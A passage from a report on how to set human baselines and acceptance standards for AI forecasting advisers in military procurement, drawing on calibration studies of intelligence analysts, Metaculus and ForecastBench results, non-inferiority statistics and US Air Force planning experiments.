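The officials also tended to overestimate the chance that a statement was true. Friedman tested this by giving half of a group one statement and the other half its opposite, for example that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, or that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two halves' average probabilities should add up to about 100 per cent. Across 280 questions the total averaged 110 per cent, and it exceeded 100 on 244 of them. A human baseline therefore depends partly on which version of a statement the testers use. Splitting the staff between the two versions, as Friedman did, removes most of this effect.

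Expertise seems to have done little to protect the officials from overconfidence. They were about as overconfident as 775 people recruited online to take one of the same surveys. Members of the public in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, did much better. Events to which they gave a 95 per cent chance happened about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for the officials. The tournament used other questions and gave people more reason to take care, so the gap does not measure skill alone.

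Most of the survey questions concerned present facts, but Friedman also collected 2,546 forecasts, and the overconfidence was worse on those. It is therefore unlikely that the factual questions produced the overconfidence. The comparison doesn't show that prediction itself makes people more overconfident, because the forecasts may have been harder.

### Turning words into numbers

Analysts mostly express probabilities in words, but a Brier score requires numbers. Words can also mislead badly. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had "a fair chance of success". The officer who wrote the phrase meant that the odds were poor, but Kennedy took it as encouragement. American intelligence guidance now recommends a short scale of terms, from "remote" through "even chance" to "almost certainly", and a 2015 directive gives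 each term a numerical range.

In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, a 2010 paper for MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman developed a way to score verbal forecasts. Several people read a report and estimate the probability it implies for an event. If their estimates are close, the average becomes the forecast. If they are far apart, the report did not really make one. Experts who have not seen the report or the estimates then judge whether the event happened.

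A 2007 estimate on Iraq said that outside actors were "not likely" to be a major driver of violence there. Five readers estimated the probability this implied that outside actors would not be a major driver, and their estimates ranged from 70 to 85 per cent. One expert later judged that outside actors had been a major driver, and another could not say because "major driver" was too vague. Lehner and colleagues had readers infer probabilities and experts judge outcomes in this way for 144 events from ten documents, eight of which came from commercial publishers. Of the 34 events that readers put at about 80 per cent, 28 happened. Overall, the inferred probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 10 percentage points, and the forecasts were slightly overconfident.

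The method gave a much worse result on classified work. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) examined 99 forecasts from 41 American intelligence reports considered high quality. Five experienced analysts who had not written the reports inferred the probabilities. A third of the events that the reports seemed to put at around 70 per cent happened, and only two of the 22 at around 50 per cent did. Miscalibration was 0.097, six times the Canadian figure.

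The readers often disagreed about what the reports meant. At least two readers estimated a probability for 83 of the questions, and on 22 of those the highest and lowest estimates were at least 50 percentage points apart.

Mandel (2019) argues in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* that the study partly measured the readers. Before opening a report, each reader had given a personal forecast on the same question, and these forecasts correlated fairly strongly (0.52) with the probabilities they later attributed to the report. The readers' own forecasts had a better Brier score (0.194) than the reports as they read them (0.252). It would be strange if analysts without special knowledge of the topic beat the experts assigned to it by that much. The five readers' scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, although they did not all handle the same questions.

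Stastny and Lehner anticipated part of this objection. The probabilities readers attributed to a report leaned the same way as the readers' personal views 61 per cent of the time, against an expected 50, which Stastny and Lehner considered a small effect. They also pointed out that analysts normally deliver forecasts in words, so asking for numbers would test something analysts do not usually do. Mandel's correlation uses more of the data and is the better evidence on bias. But the point about words matters to a buyer, because an officer who reads a report also has to guess what "likely" means.

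The Canadian score of 0.074 measures numerical forecasts that the unit's customers never saw, because the unit kept the numbers in internal drafts and left them out of the finished reports. When Mandel and Irwin modelled readers who apply their own interpretation to the verbal probability terms, accuracy fell substantially. A buyer could compare an adviser that gives percentages with the numbers in the analysts' drafts or with officers' interpretations of the finished reports. The second comparison is much easier to pass, and some of the adviser's advantage would come simply from printing a number.

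Overconfidence occurs whether people express probabilities in numbers or words. Friedman had some officials answer with the recommended terms, and 32 per cent of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

### Why the scores differ

The table compares the main results. Its last column is the square root of the miscalibration term, which can be read as a typical gap, in percentage points, between the stated probability and how often the event occurred.

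| Judgements | Brier score | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian unit's reviewed forecasts, 2005–2011 | 0.074 | 13 |
| US nuclear estimates, 1960–1966 | 0.12 | 11 |
| Experienced US analysts, before reading a report | 0.194 | Not reported |
| US intelligence reports, as those analysts read them | 0.252 | 31 |
| Officials' survey answers, 2015–2023 | 0.280 | Not reported |
| US nuclear estimates, 1957–1958 | 0.38 | 43 |

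Part of the spread comes from how people worked. The Canadian forecasts were reviewed by a manager and often several colleagues, and the analysts knew they might have to defend them. The officials answered dozens of questions in one sitting, with nothing at stake except feedback on their biases. Friedman presents the officials' results as a measure of intuition and argues that intuition still matters, because first impressions colour later analysis and officials often have no time for more. The right comparison group depends on the adviser's job. A system that answers a watch officer's questions at night should be compared with the officer's intuition, and one that drafts strategic assessments with the whole review process.

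The questions differed as well. Analysts writing a report can leave out anything too unclear to forecast, but officials taking a survey have to answer every question. Stastny and Lehner could not firmly explain their poor results, but suspected that their questions were unusually hard. Their procedure may also have contributed, because they rewrote many forecasts as questions about narrower events. In their invented example, a warning of widespread fighting becomes a question about at least 100 deaths within a week, before a set date. But 28 questions kept the reports' vaguer language, and the errors on those were just as large.

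About 18 of the 99 events in Stastny and Lehner's study happened. A forecast of 18 per cent for every event would have scored about 0.15, better than the reports, the readers' first forecasts or the internal prediction market (where analysts bet points on outcomes) that the study was testing. Nobody knew that rate in advance, but the comparison suggests that the analysts who wrote the reports, or their readers, expected too many events to happen, which was also the error in the nuclear estimates of the 1950s.

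Scorers also leave out forecasts that are too vague, which makes people's scores look better. When Mandel and Barnes gave partial scores to forecasts with ambiguous outcomes and included them, the Canadian figure worsened from 0.074 to 0.090. Treating words such as "could" and "might" as 50 per cent gave 0.097. Both are still good scores, but their 2017 follow-up had to exclude 1,609 of its 3,622 forecasts, or 44 per cent. If the remaining forecasts had scored 0.074 and each excluded one had counted as 50 per cent, the average would have been about 0.15. The follow-up found that even on this assumption the analysts would have done much better than guesswork. An AI adviser will normally have to give a figure for every question, so for a fair comparison an analyst who answers "might" should be scored as having said 50 per cent, rather than having that question left out.

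"As good as our analysts" can therefore mean different things. The alarmist adviser scored 0.16. With a non-inferiority margin of 0.03, it would fail against a human score of 0.074 or 0.12 and pass easily against 0.194 or 0.280. An adviser that answered 50 per cent to every question would pass against Friedman's officials even with no margin. A contract that sets a human baseline has to specify the questions, the group of people, how long they get, whether anyone reviews their answers and what happens when they decline to give a number.

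### How training and correction move the baseline

Even a carefully measured baseline can change soon afterwards. Before the survey, Friedman gave a random half of some groups a short text explaining that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have scored better with less certainty. People spent an average of two minutes on it and then scored 0.274, about 6 per cent better than the 0.291 scored by those who had not seen it. Almost all of the gain came from greater caution.

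That is enough to reverse a decision, because with a margin of 0.02, an adviser that scores 0.30 on the same questions passes against untrained officials but fails against those who had two minutes of training. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts. Longer training has done as well or better. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores in forecasting tournaments by 6 to 11 per cent.

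Training can also worsen calibration. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts on the populations of large cities before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial course. In one task, the analysts gave ranges that they were 90 per cent sure contained the true figure. They were badly overconfident at first, and the course helped. In the other task, they judged statements true or false and said how sure they were. They were underconfident at first, and the course made them more so. The change in an analyst's calibration on one task had no detectable relation to the change on the other.

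Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered confidence and did not teach analysts to judge when confidence was justified. The course would have looked very effective if they had used only the ranges. The same analysts erred in opposite directions on two tasks about the same subject, so a group of analysts does not have one fixed level of calibration. A similar course might well harm a unit like the one in Canada, whose working forecasts were already too cautious.

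Correcting the forecasts afterwards can do more than training, and it requires nothing of the analysts. Mandel and Barnes took each stated probability *f* and replaced it with

t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

If *a* is greater than 1, the formula pushes every forecast away from 50 per cent. Among values tried between 1 and 3, the best was 2.2, which turns 60 per cent into 71, 75 into 92 and 90 into 99. It cut the typical gap from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. A simpler version, which moved each forecast to another step on the unit's own scale (75 per cent to 90, for example), reduced the gap to 4.6 points.

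The formula does not change which forecasts share a probability, so discrimination stays at 0.182. The Brier score falls by a fifth, to 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.002 = 0.060, without any new information about the Middle East. Some of that gain may be an artefact, because Mandel and Barnes chose the value of *a* using the same forecasts on which they measured the improvement.

They warn other organisations against copying the correction without first studying their own forecasts. For example, the formula would raise the 90 per cent answers from Friedman's officials to 99 per cent, although the statements were true only 57 per cent of the time. The correction can also mislead policy makers who have already learned to read a cautious unit's "likely" as "very likely", because they will adjust the corrected forecast again.

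A buyer can apply the same kind of correction to an AI adviser, using past results to adjust its probabilities. A fair comparison with human analysts adjusts both sets of probabilities or neither. If the vendor adjusts only the adviser's, the adviser gains an advantage that has little to do with its judgement.

Organisations can also learn on their own. The nuclear estimates improved sharply between 1958 and 1960, and Miller concludes that the intelligence community had learned from its early failures. The appendix considers other explanations, such as photographs from the first spy satellites, but these mostly covered different countries from those where the estimates improved. A baseline from 1958 would have been far too easy to beat two years later. Measuring a baseline may also speed up this kind of learning, because it gives analysts a record of their errors that most of them have never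 had.

### Testing people without AI

All the judgements in these studies date from before 2024, and none of the studies looked at people who work with AI. Pentagon staff now use generative AI on a large scale, so a tester can no longer assume that an analyst reached an answer without it.

Friedman asked participants not to look up the answers and relied on them to comply. Cheating would not have undermined the study's finding that officials were inaccurate, because it would have made them look more accurate. But it could mislead a buyer who compares officers with an AI adviser. An officer who secretly asks a chatbot will probably raise the human score, and if the chatbot runs on the same model as the adviser, the buyer is partly comparing the system with itself.

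Dependence on AI could also weaken the human baseline. Analysts who let a model produce the first version of every estimate may get less practice at forming their own. None of these studies can settle whether this reduces their skill, but the effect of such a loss on an acceptance decision is easy to work out. In the border sector example, the analysts' score of 0.14 and the margin of 0.03 set the limit at 0.17. If the analysts' unaided score later slips to 0.18, the limit becomes 0.21, and the spreadsheet that only reports the historical attack rate would pass.

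Testers can keep people from using AI by putting them in a supervised room without a network connection. That works for survey questions, which take minutes, but it cannot reproduce the work behind the Canadian forecasts, where drafts went back and forth between analysts, managers and other officials. To measure that kind of work without AI, a unit would have to stop using AI on live assessments and then wait up to a year for the forecasts to come due, and few commanders would agree to that. Forecasts from old archives were made without AI, but if a model was trained on later text, that text may include the outcomes. Hurried work is the easiest human performance to measure without AI, and in the published studies hurried answers scored far worse than the Canadian unit's reviewed forecasts.

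## Comparing an AI adviser with people

A contract that sets a human baseline needs to state which people the adviser will be compared with, their working conditions, how they and the adviser will be scored, and how much worse the adviser may be. Researchers who build AI tests have often skipped this comparison. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 32.4 per cent included a human baseline. Only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

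*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. Under the standard, developers should report how many people took the human test, under what conditions, and how that test differed from the AI's. A developer without a human baseline has to explain why and justify the reference point it uses instead. A defence buyer could put the same questions to a vendor. But the standard governs what developers disclose, so a developer could comply with it and still have tested a badly chosen group of people.

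### Choosing the people

"Our analysts" could mean the average analyst, the best analyst, a team whose forecasts are combined, or the whole process that produces a reviewed report.

Suppose three analysts put the chance of an attack at 50, 70 and 90 per cent, and the attack comes. Their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117. Their average forecast, 70 per cent, scores 0.09. The improvement doesn't depend on luck. For J people with forecasts fⱼ and an average forecast f̄,

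(f̄ − o)² = (1/J) Σ (fⱼ − o)² − (1/J) Σ (fⱼ − f̄)²

The last term is the variance of the forecasts, so the combined forecast beats the average analyst's score by that amount whatever the outcome. If a headquarters normally pools its analysts' forecasts and the buyer uses the average analyst's score as the baseline, the standard is too lenient by this variance, which is 0.027 here.

The best individual is harder to identify, because whoever scores highest on a short test was probably lucky as well as good. Testers can avoid this problem by using one set of questions to choose the person and another to compare that person with the AI. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments between people and AI forecasting systems ("bots"). It uses the same method to choose its team of ten bots, selecting them using only questions that the people do not answer.

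An AI's rank against people depends on which people are included, so a vendor could truthfully advertise either a high or a low ranking from the same tournament. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a bot running Claude 4.5 Sonnet placed 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which puts it in the top 3 per cent. It also placed 33rd against the 54 people who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, but that was below the middle of this smaller group.

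### The same test for both sides

Metaculus also runs a contest between bots and ten professional forecasters, whom it selects for their record on the site. A buyer could reasonably copy the spring 2026 arrangements, which *FutureEval Spring Results* describes. The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots answered the same question in the last hour and a half of that period and could not see what the professionals had said.

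Equal information is harder to arrange for a military adviser. To compare judgement, the buyer should give the adviser and the human analyst the same file. To learn what would happen if the adviser took over the task, the buyer should let each use its normal sources. The adviser could then read more sensor reports than any person could, and the analyst could phone an attaché. The second test is closer to what the buyer is paying for, but its result holds only while both sides keep those sources.

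The way forecasters enter their answers can also favour bots or people. On some Metaculus questions with only whole-number answers, bots put all their probability on the whole numbers, which people drawing a curve on a screen could not do. Metaculus changed the format of those questions. Its system also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the allowed range, so bots are not penalised for their worst answers. A defence tester should score such answers, because nobody will filter them out in service.

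Once both sides have answered, the tester scores them in pairs. For question *i*, let *a* be the adviser's forecast and *h* the human one:

Dᵢ = (aᵢ − oᵢ)² − (hᵢ − oᵢ)²

A positive D means the adviser did worse on that question. Pairing helps because both sides tend to do badly on the same surprising outcomes, and subtracting one error from the other removes much of that shared difficulty. If each side's squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the two sets have a correlation of about 0.7, the differences have a standard deviation of about 0.15.

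Results often appear instead as the skill score described earlier, but the reference can be any forecaster, not just the base rate:

S = 1 − B/R

Here R is the reference's Brier score on the same questions. In the border sector, stating the base rate scores 0.21. Against that reference, the alarmist adviser's 0.16 gives it a skill score of 24 per cent, and the analysts' 0.14 gives them 33 per cent. With the analysts as the reference, the adviser's skill score is minus 14 per cent. Readers therefore need to know the reference to interpret a skill score. Skill scores also exaggerate small gaps on easy questions. For example, an adviser that scores 0.03 where analysts score 0.02 has a skill score of minus 50 per cent. The plain difference between Brier scores is safer for an acceptance decision because a buyer can convert it into losses.

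### The margin and the number of questions

If the ratio of moving costs to losses is evenly spread, as assumed earlier, a Brier score difference of *d* adds an average of *d*L/2 to the cost of each decision, where L is the loss. With L at 10 million, a margin of 0.01 therefore allows the adviser to cost an average of 50,000 more per decision than the analysts would. A commander might well accept that in exchange for getting answers within seconds at any hour.

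A margin that looks small can also allow a large drop in performance. The border analysts improve on the base rate by 0.07, so with a margin of 0.03, an adviser could pass even if its improvement were 43 per cent smaller than theirs.

Because any test uses a limited number of questions, the buyer needs a rule that allows for chance. Drug trials use one called a non-inferiority test. It starts from the assumption that the adviser is worse than the people by at least the margin, and accepts the adviser only if the results make that implausible. If D̄ is the average difference over *n* questions and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences, the adviser passes when

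D̄ + 1.645 s/√n < d

The figure 1.645 limits the risk of a wrong acceptance: an adviser that is truly worse by the full margin has a 5 per cent chance of passing. The buyer also wants a good adviser to have a fair chance. For one that is truly equal to the people to pass 80 per cent of the time, which statisticians call 80 per cent power, the test needs

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) s/d)²

With a standard deviation of 0.15, a margin of 0.01 requires about 1,390 questions, and a margin of 0.02 requires about 350. With 1,390 questions, the adviser's average error can be at most 0.0034 above the people's. This is about a third of the margin, because the rest allows for chance variation.

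The number depends heavily on how good the adviser really is.

| Margin | Adviser truly 0.005 better | Truly equal | Truly 0.005 worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 620 | 1,390 | 5,560 |
| 0.02 | 220 | 350 | 620 |
| 0.03 | 115 | 155 | 220 |

If the AI adviser and the people answer different questions, the comparison loses the benefit of pairing. Testing against a margin of 0.01 then requires about 4,950 questions for each side, if the squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.2.

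One forecast a week in one border sector would take 27 years to produce 1,390 results. Testing 27 sectors for a year yields about the same number, but one political crisis may set off attacks in many of them at once. If the differences in any two sectors in the same week are correlated at just 0.1, the 1,404 forecasts carry as much information as about 390 independent ones, which is enough for a margin of 0.02 but far too few for 0.01.

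### "Not significantly different" and the Metaculus results

Many comparisons use an ordinary significance test, which starts from the opposite assumption, that the two sides are equal, and checks for evidence against it. A non-significant result may mean that the two sides are equal or that the test was too short to detect a difference. Suppose an adviser does 0.03 worse than analysts over 50 questions. With the same standard deviation of 0.15, this difference is not statistically significant, yet the results are compatible with a true shortfall of more than 0.06. A short test therefore helps a vendor who needs only "no significant difference", but it makes a non-inferiority test harder to pass.

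The Metaculus contests provide real examples. To score the bot team on a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of the result by 100. Zero means they did equally well, and minus 5 is roughly equivalent to the bots giving the actual outcome 76 per cent when the professionals gave it 80. The figures up to spring 2026 come from *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the summer score comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

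| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (calculated from the p-value) |

The difference between the AI and the professionals was not statistically significant in the last quarter of 2024, but the professionals clearly won the next two seasons. A buyer who had read the first result as parity would have been wrong.

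By summer 2026 the gap had shrunk to 0.26 points, with a p-value of 0.935. This means that if the sides were equal, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 93.5 per cent of the time. It is not the probability that they are equal. The gap and p-value imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, against 1.8 in spring, so the summer result is weaker evidence that bots are no worse, despite its smaller gap. With a margin of 5 points, the spring team would pass a non-inferiority test because its shortfall was plausibly no more than 4.3 points. The summer team would fail because its shortfall could have been about 5.6.

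Metaculus warns against reading the spring result as a tie, and the 99 shared questions were too few to establish one. Given the spread of scores that season, a margin of 1 point would have required about 2,000 questions. The bots' improvement since 2025 is much more certain than their exact position relative to the professionals. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in spring, but only four did by summer.

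Which AI was used in the comparison mattered as much as which people were. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and only the ten best, selected beforehand, matched the professionals. A buyer should therefore test the particular system on offer, because AI systems differ in skill.

### ForecastBench and the frozen baseline

Metaculus hires people again each season, while ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with forecasts made in July 2024 by superforecasters (people selected for outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). In July 2026 the institute announced that several systems had probably reached parity with the superforecasters. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a p-value of 0.41 from a test of whether the top system, from the company Cassi AI, was less accurate than the superforecasters.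 For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the values ranged from 0.14 to 0.16.

As with Metaculus, these p-values show only that the test did not detect a difference. A rough non-inferiority test is possible on half of the benchmark, the "market questions", which the institute takes from four public forecasting platforms. For these questions, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how far each entrant's average squared error fell below that of the market price on the day forecasts were due. The superforecasters had an average squared error of 0.0830 on 57 questions, compared with 0.1003 for the market, which gives them an advantage of 0.0173 and a skill score of 17 per cent. Cassi's advantage, on different questions, was 0.0220. Given the uncertainty Dominus reports for the two advantages, Cassi could plausibly be up to 0.016 worse than the superforecasters, so it would pass with a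 margin of 0.02 and fail with 0.01.

That calculation assumes that subtracting the market's error makes the two sets of questions equally hard. Dominus checked this and found that forecasters in general gain more on the market when its price is uncertain, but the effect on the superforecasters' score was negligible, at 0.0006.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the answer, objected within days. Its response, *Not So Fast*, argued that "parity" here means matching a two-year-old snapshot of people who worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. The company's earlier critique, *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, complained that participants faced many questions under severe time pressure, with about eight forecasters per question. Good Judgment's own smallest contracts typically use 16 or more forecasters, who can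 revise their forecasts as news arrives.

This objection is sound if the buyer is comparing the AI with a team that discusses and revises its work. It is weaker against the institute's narrower claim, because the benchmark already uses the median of the superforecasters' answers, which captures some of the benefit of combining them. The age of the baseline is a bigger problem, because it means people and machines have to be tested on different questions. It also gives developers an advantage the human forecasters never had, because developers can now study the benchmark's published question types and data sources.

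The second dispute is about the kinds of questions in the benchmark. Half come automatically from data series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The institute accepts that language models may have an advantage on these, and regards the market questions as in some ways a better test of human-like judgement. Good Judgment replied that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are effectively data questions, and that its clients ask about novel geopolitical situations. How much this matters to a defence buyer depends on the adviser's job. It matters less for a weekly forecast of attacks in a border sector with years of records, which is quite close to a data question, than for a forecast of whether a neighbour's army will split after a disputed election.

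Good Judgment's third objection, that the machines may be copying market prices, is the most serious for military use. Every market question came with the market's price from ten days before forecasts were due. The institute had earlier found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw, and that it repeated the price on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus measured the value of the price on the benchmark's scale, the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the Brier score. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 50.

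| Forecaster, market questions | Brier Index, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Institute's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Three-quarters of the systems on the leaderboard did no better than copying the market price. Cassi and the superforecasters both did better, and the superforecasters had also seen the price, so copying does not explain the top result. Nobody outside the company can tell whether Cassi's system looks up fresher prices when it submits. Classified questions have no public market price, so an adviser that relies on such prices may be hardly better than a coin toss, as the institute's simpler models were. A buyer can test for this reliance by withholding market prices.

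The company also cites a *Financial Times* comparison on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system relied on market trackers and only matched the market, while superforecasters beat the market. Its example is the September 2025 decision, when the superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100 per cent and the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but their Brier score on that one question was less than 0.01 better than the market's, which is very little evidence of better judgement.

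In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a superforecaster points out that if enough systems are tested, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. Early leads on ForecastBench have been unstable in this way. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on its preliminary board in March 2026, but three had dropped back by mid-April. A weak system can also pass by chance in a procurement. If 20 vendors each offer an adviser that is worse than the analysts by the full margin, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes a 5 per cent test is 64 per cent. The obvious remedy is to retest the winner on fresh questions.

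The superforecasters' published Brier Index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed, because the index depends on the difficulty of a growing pool of questions. A fixed threshold on this index would therefore change in meaning, as one on AA-Omniscience would have.

The institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results appear to be public as of early December. Good Judgment expects that repeating the old design would only bring the human baseline up to date. New forecasts would allow a comparison of people and current systems on the same questions, but they alone would not add teamwork or harder topics.

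With live baselines, it is again difficult to test people without AI. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) notes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks they are close.

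The two benchmarks have different designs but agree fairly well. The best AI systems of 2026 forecast public events about as accurately as the best people. Judging by the calibration studies, most defence staffs would fall well short of that standard. Neither benchmark can show whether the result carries over to secret sources and questions that have no prediction market.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

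The US Air Force has directly compared people and AI on military work in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The Department of War (the Pentagon) reported that their accuracy was "on par with human performance". It added that one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasted the enthusiastic official release with a more measured assessment at a conference a few days later.

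An AI adviser and a person can be equally accurate but create very different workloads. If a tool produces 6,000 solutions and 70 per cent are valid, somebody has to find and discard the other 1,800.

In the third experiment, in September 2025, AI tools from six companies and military staff from the United States, Canada and Britain drew up courses of action, which are alternative plans for a commander to choose from. The problems included planning an air strike and protecting a disabled navy ship. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* reports that the best tool's plans were 97 per cent "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 per cent for the staff's plans. The staff took about 19 minutes and the AI tools took less than one, according to Nellis Air Force Base.

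Chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 49 percentage points, which would be about five times its standard error even with just 30 independent plans on each side. But the comparison itself is flawed. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told Breaking Defense that the scenario deliberately took the staff outside their normal training. Most of them knew air operations, but the problems also involved other services and electronic warfare, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. They worked under deliberate time pressure, with unclassified approximations of their usual data.

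The test was fair in that the tools were also new to the scenario and both sides received the same 20 or so pages of briefing material beforehand. But people forgot or misremembered the material under pressure, while the best tools retained all of it. The company behind the 97 per cent result had also reworked every spreadsheet and narrative into a form its software could process, which a headquarters in a fast-moving crisis might not have time to do.

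The headline comparison also set the best of six tools against the people as a whole. A fair comparison would set the best tool against the best human team, or the average tool against the people as a whole. Because nobody carried out the plans, the result depends on assessors' opinions of what is workable. A buyer who repeats the exercise should make sure the assessors do not know which plans came from a machine.

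A baseline of 48 per cent may be realistic for a small headquarters that would have to handle unfamiliar problems with junior staff, but it would be a poor one for an experienced joint planning staff. Running a familiar scenario alongside the unfamiliar one would show how much of the gap comes from the staff's lack of practice. The Air Force's Ohlund said that none of the six tools was ready for operational use, and drawing up courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

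### What scored questions leave out

Forecasting tests begin after somebody has written a clear question, which is part of an analyst's work. In Good Judgment's trials, AI systems proposed questions that relied on nonexistent data or had ambiguous criteria for deciding the answer. The tests also score only a probability. As de Neufville argues, a decision-maker needs to know why an event is likely and what would make it more or less likely. An adviser could match the analysts' Brier score without giving useful information about either.

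A comparison with people also cannot reveal errors that both sides share, because an adviser that makes the same mistake as the people will show no shortfall against them. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. As an example, Alexander cites a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, within the year.

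Officers also usually want conditional forecasts, such as whether an attack will come if they reinforce the sector. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to believed that the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but would not guess whether the systems were better or worse than an average intelligent person. The institute is working on a better measurement.

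These forecasts are hard to score because only one of the two conditions comes true. If the officer reinforces, the forecast for staying put cannot be checked. Those that can be scored can still mislead, even if they are perfectly calibrated.

Suppose an officer reinforces a sector in the 20 most threatening weeks out of 100. Attacks would have come in 60 per cent of those weeks without reinforcements, and reinforcing cuts that to 30 per cent. Attacks come in 5 per cent of the other 80 weeks. An adviser that learns from this record will forecast a 30 per cent chance of attack if the officer reinforces and 5 per cent if not. Both forecasts will match what happens, and an analyst reading the same record might well give the same answers. But an officer who read the difference between them as the effect of reinforcing would conclude that it makes an attack six times as likely, when it halves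 the risk.

Testing whether an adviser understands cause and effect requires knowing what would have happened if a decision had been different. Alexander writes that the institute uses Freeciv, a computer strategy game, for this. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on as many times as they like, then score forecasts against the true effect of that decision. The real world is harder to forecast than a game, but the drop in accuracy from ordinary to conditional to causal questions might be similar in both. Armed forces could do the same with computer wargames, giving the same altered decisions to the adviser and to their own planners, although the "true" effects would be only as realistic as the game's rules.

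## Improvement over the system in use

The third acceptance standard compares a proposed AI adviser with the incumbent, which is whatever the headquarters already uses to judge the chance of an attack, even if that is only a spreadsheet and a colonel's experience. The strict version requires the AI adviser to do better by a stated margin. The lenient version allows it to do slightly worse, usually because it is faster or cheaper, or because the vendor no longer supports the old system.

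### Which incumbent?

The incumbent can be older software, an earlier version of the same model, or the whole procedure people now use, including their tools, to reach an answer. In the border sector, the spreadsheet that reports the historical attack rate scores 0.21. Suppose an earlier model scores 0.18 and the analysts scored their 0.14 by following their normal procedure, which includes consulting the spreadsheet. The alarmist adviser scores 0.16, and the buyer requires an improvement of 0.04.

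| Incumbent | Its Brier score | Highest score the buyer accepts | Result for the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | 0.21 | 0.17 | Accept |
| Earlier model | 0.18 | 0.14 | Reject |
| Analysts with the spreadsheet | 0.14 | 0.10 | Reject |

The buyer should choose the incumbent based on what the adviser will replace, even though a vendor would prefer a comparison with the spreadsheet. If the analysts will move to other work, the incumbent is their procedure. If they will stay and read the adviser's figure before giving their own, the fair comparison is between analysts with the spreadsheet and analysts with the adviser, and the tester should score the figures the analysts finally report.

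An adviser that is worse than the analysts can still improve their forecasts, which a test of the adviser alone would not show. If the analysts average their forecasts with the adviser's, the combined score is the mean of the adviser's 0.16 and the analysts' 0.14, which is 0.15, minus a quarter of the mean squared gap between the two sets of forecasts. The combined score therefore improves on the analysts' 0.14 whenever the two sets typically differ by more than 20 percentage points.

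### What the purchase changes

When a buyer rejects an adviser, the officers go on using the system they have. If a fixed threshold makes the buyer keep the spreadsheet instead of the alarmist adviser, the Brier score is 0.05 worse. By the earlier conversion, this increases the average loss per decision by 2.5 per cent of L, the loss from an attack that the defenders did not prepare for. If L is 10 million, the increase is 250,000.

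The main argument for requiring improvement over the system in use is that the comparison measures the difference the purchase would make, and nobody has to define an ideal adviser first. European railway rules accept a similar comparison with an existing reference system. Testers can also see which system scores better without assigning a monetary value to lives.

The required gain, *m*, does need a price. Let switching cost S, including integration and retraining, and let the adviser serve N decisions before its own replacement. A gain of *m* saves *m*L/2 per decision, so the purchase pays for itself when

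m > 2S/(NL)

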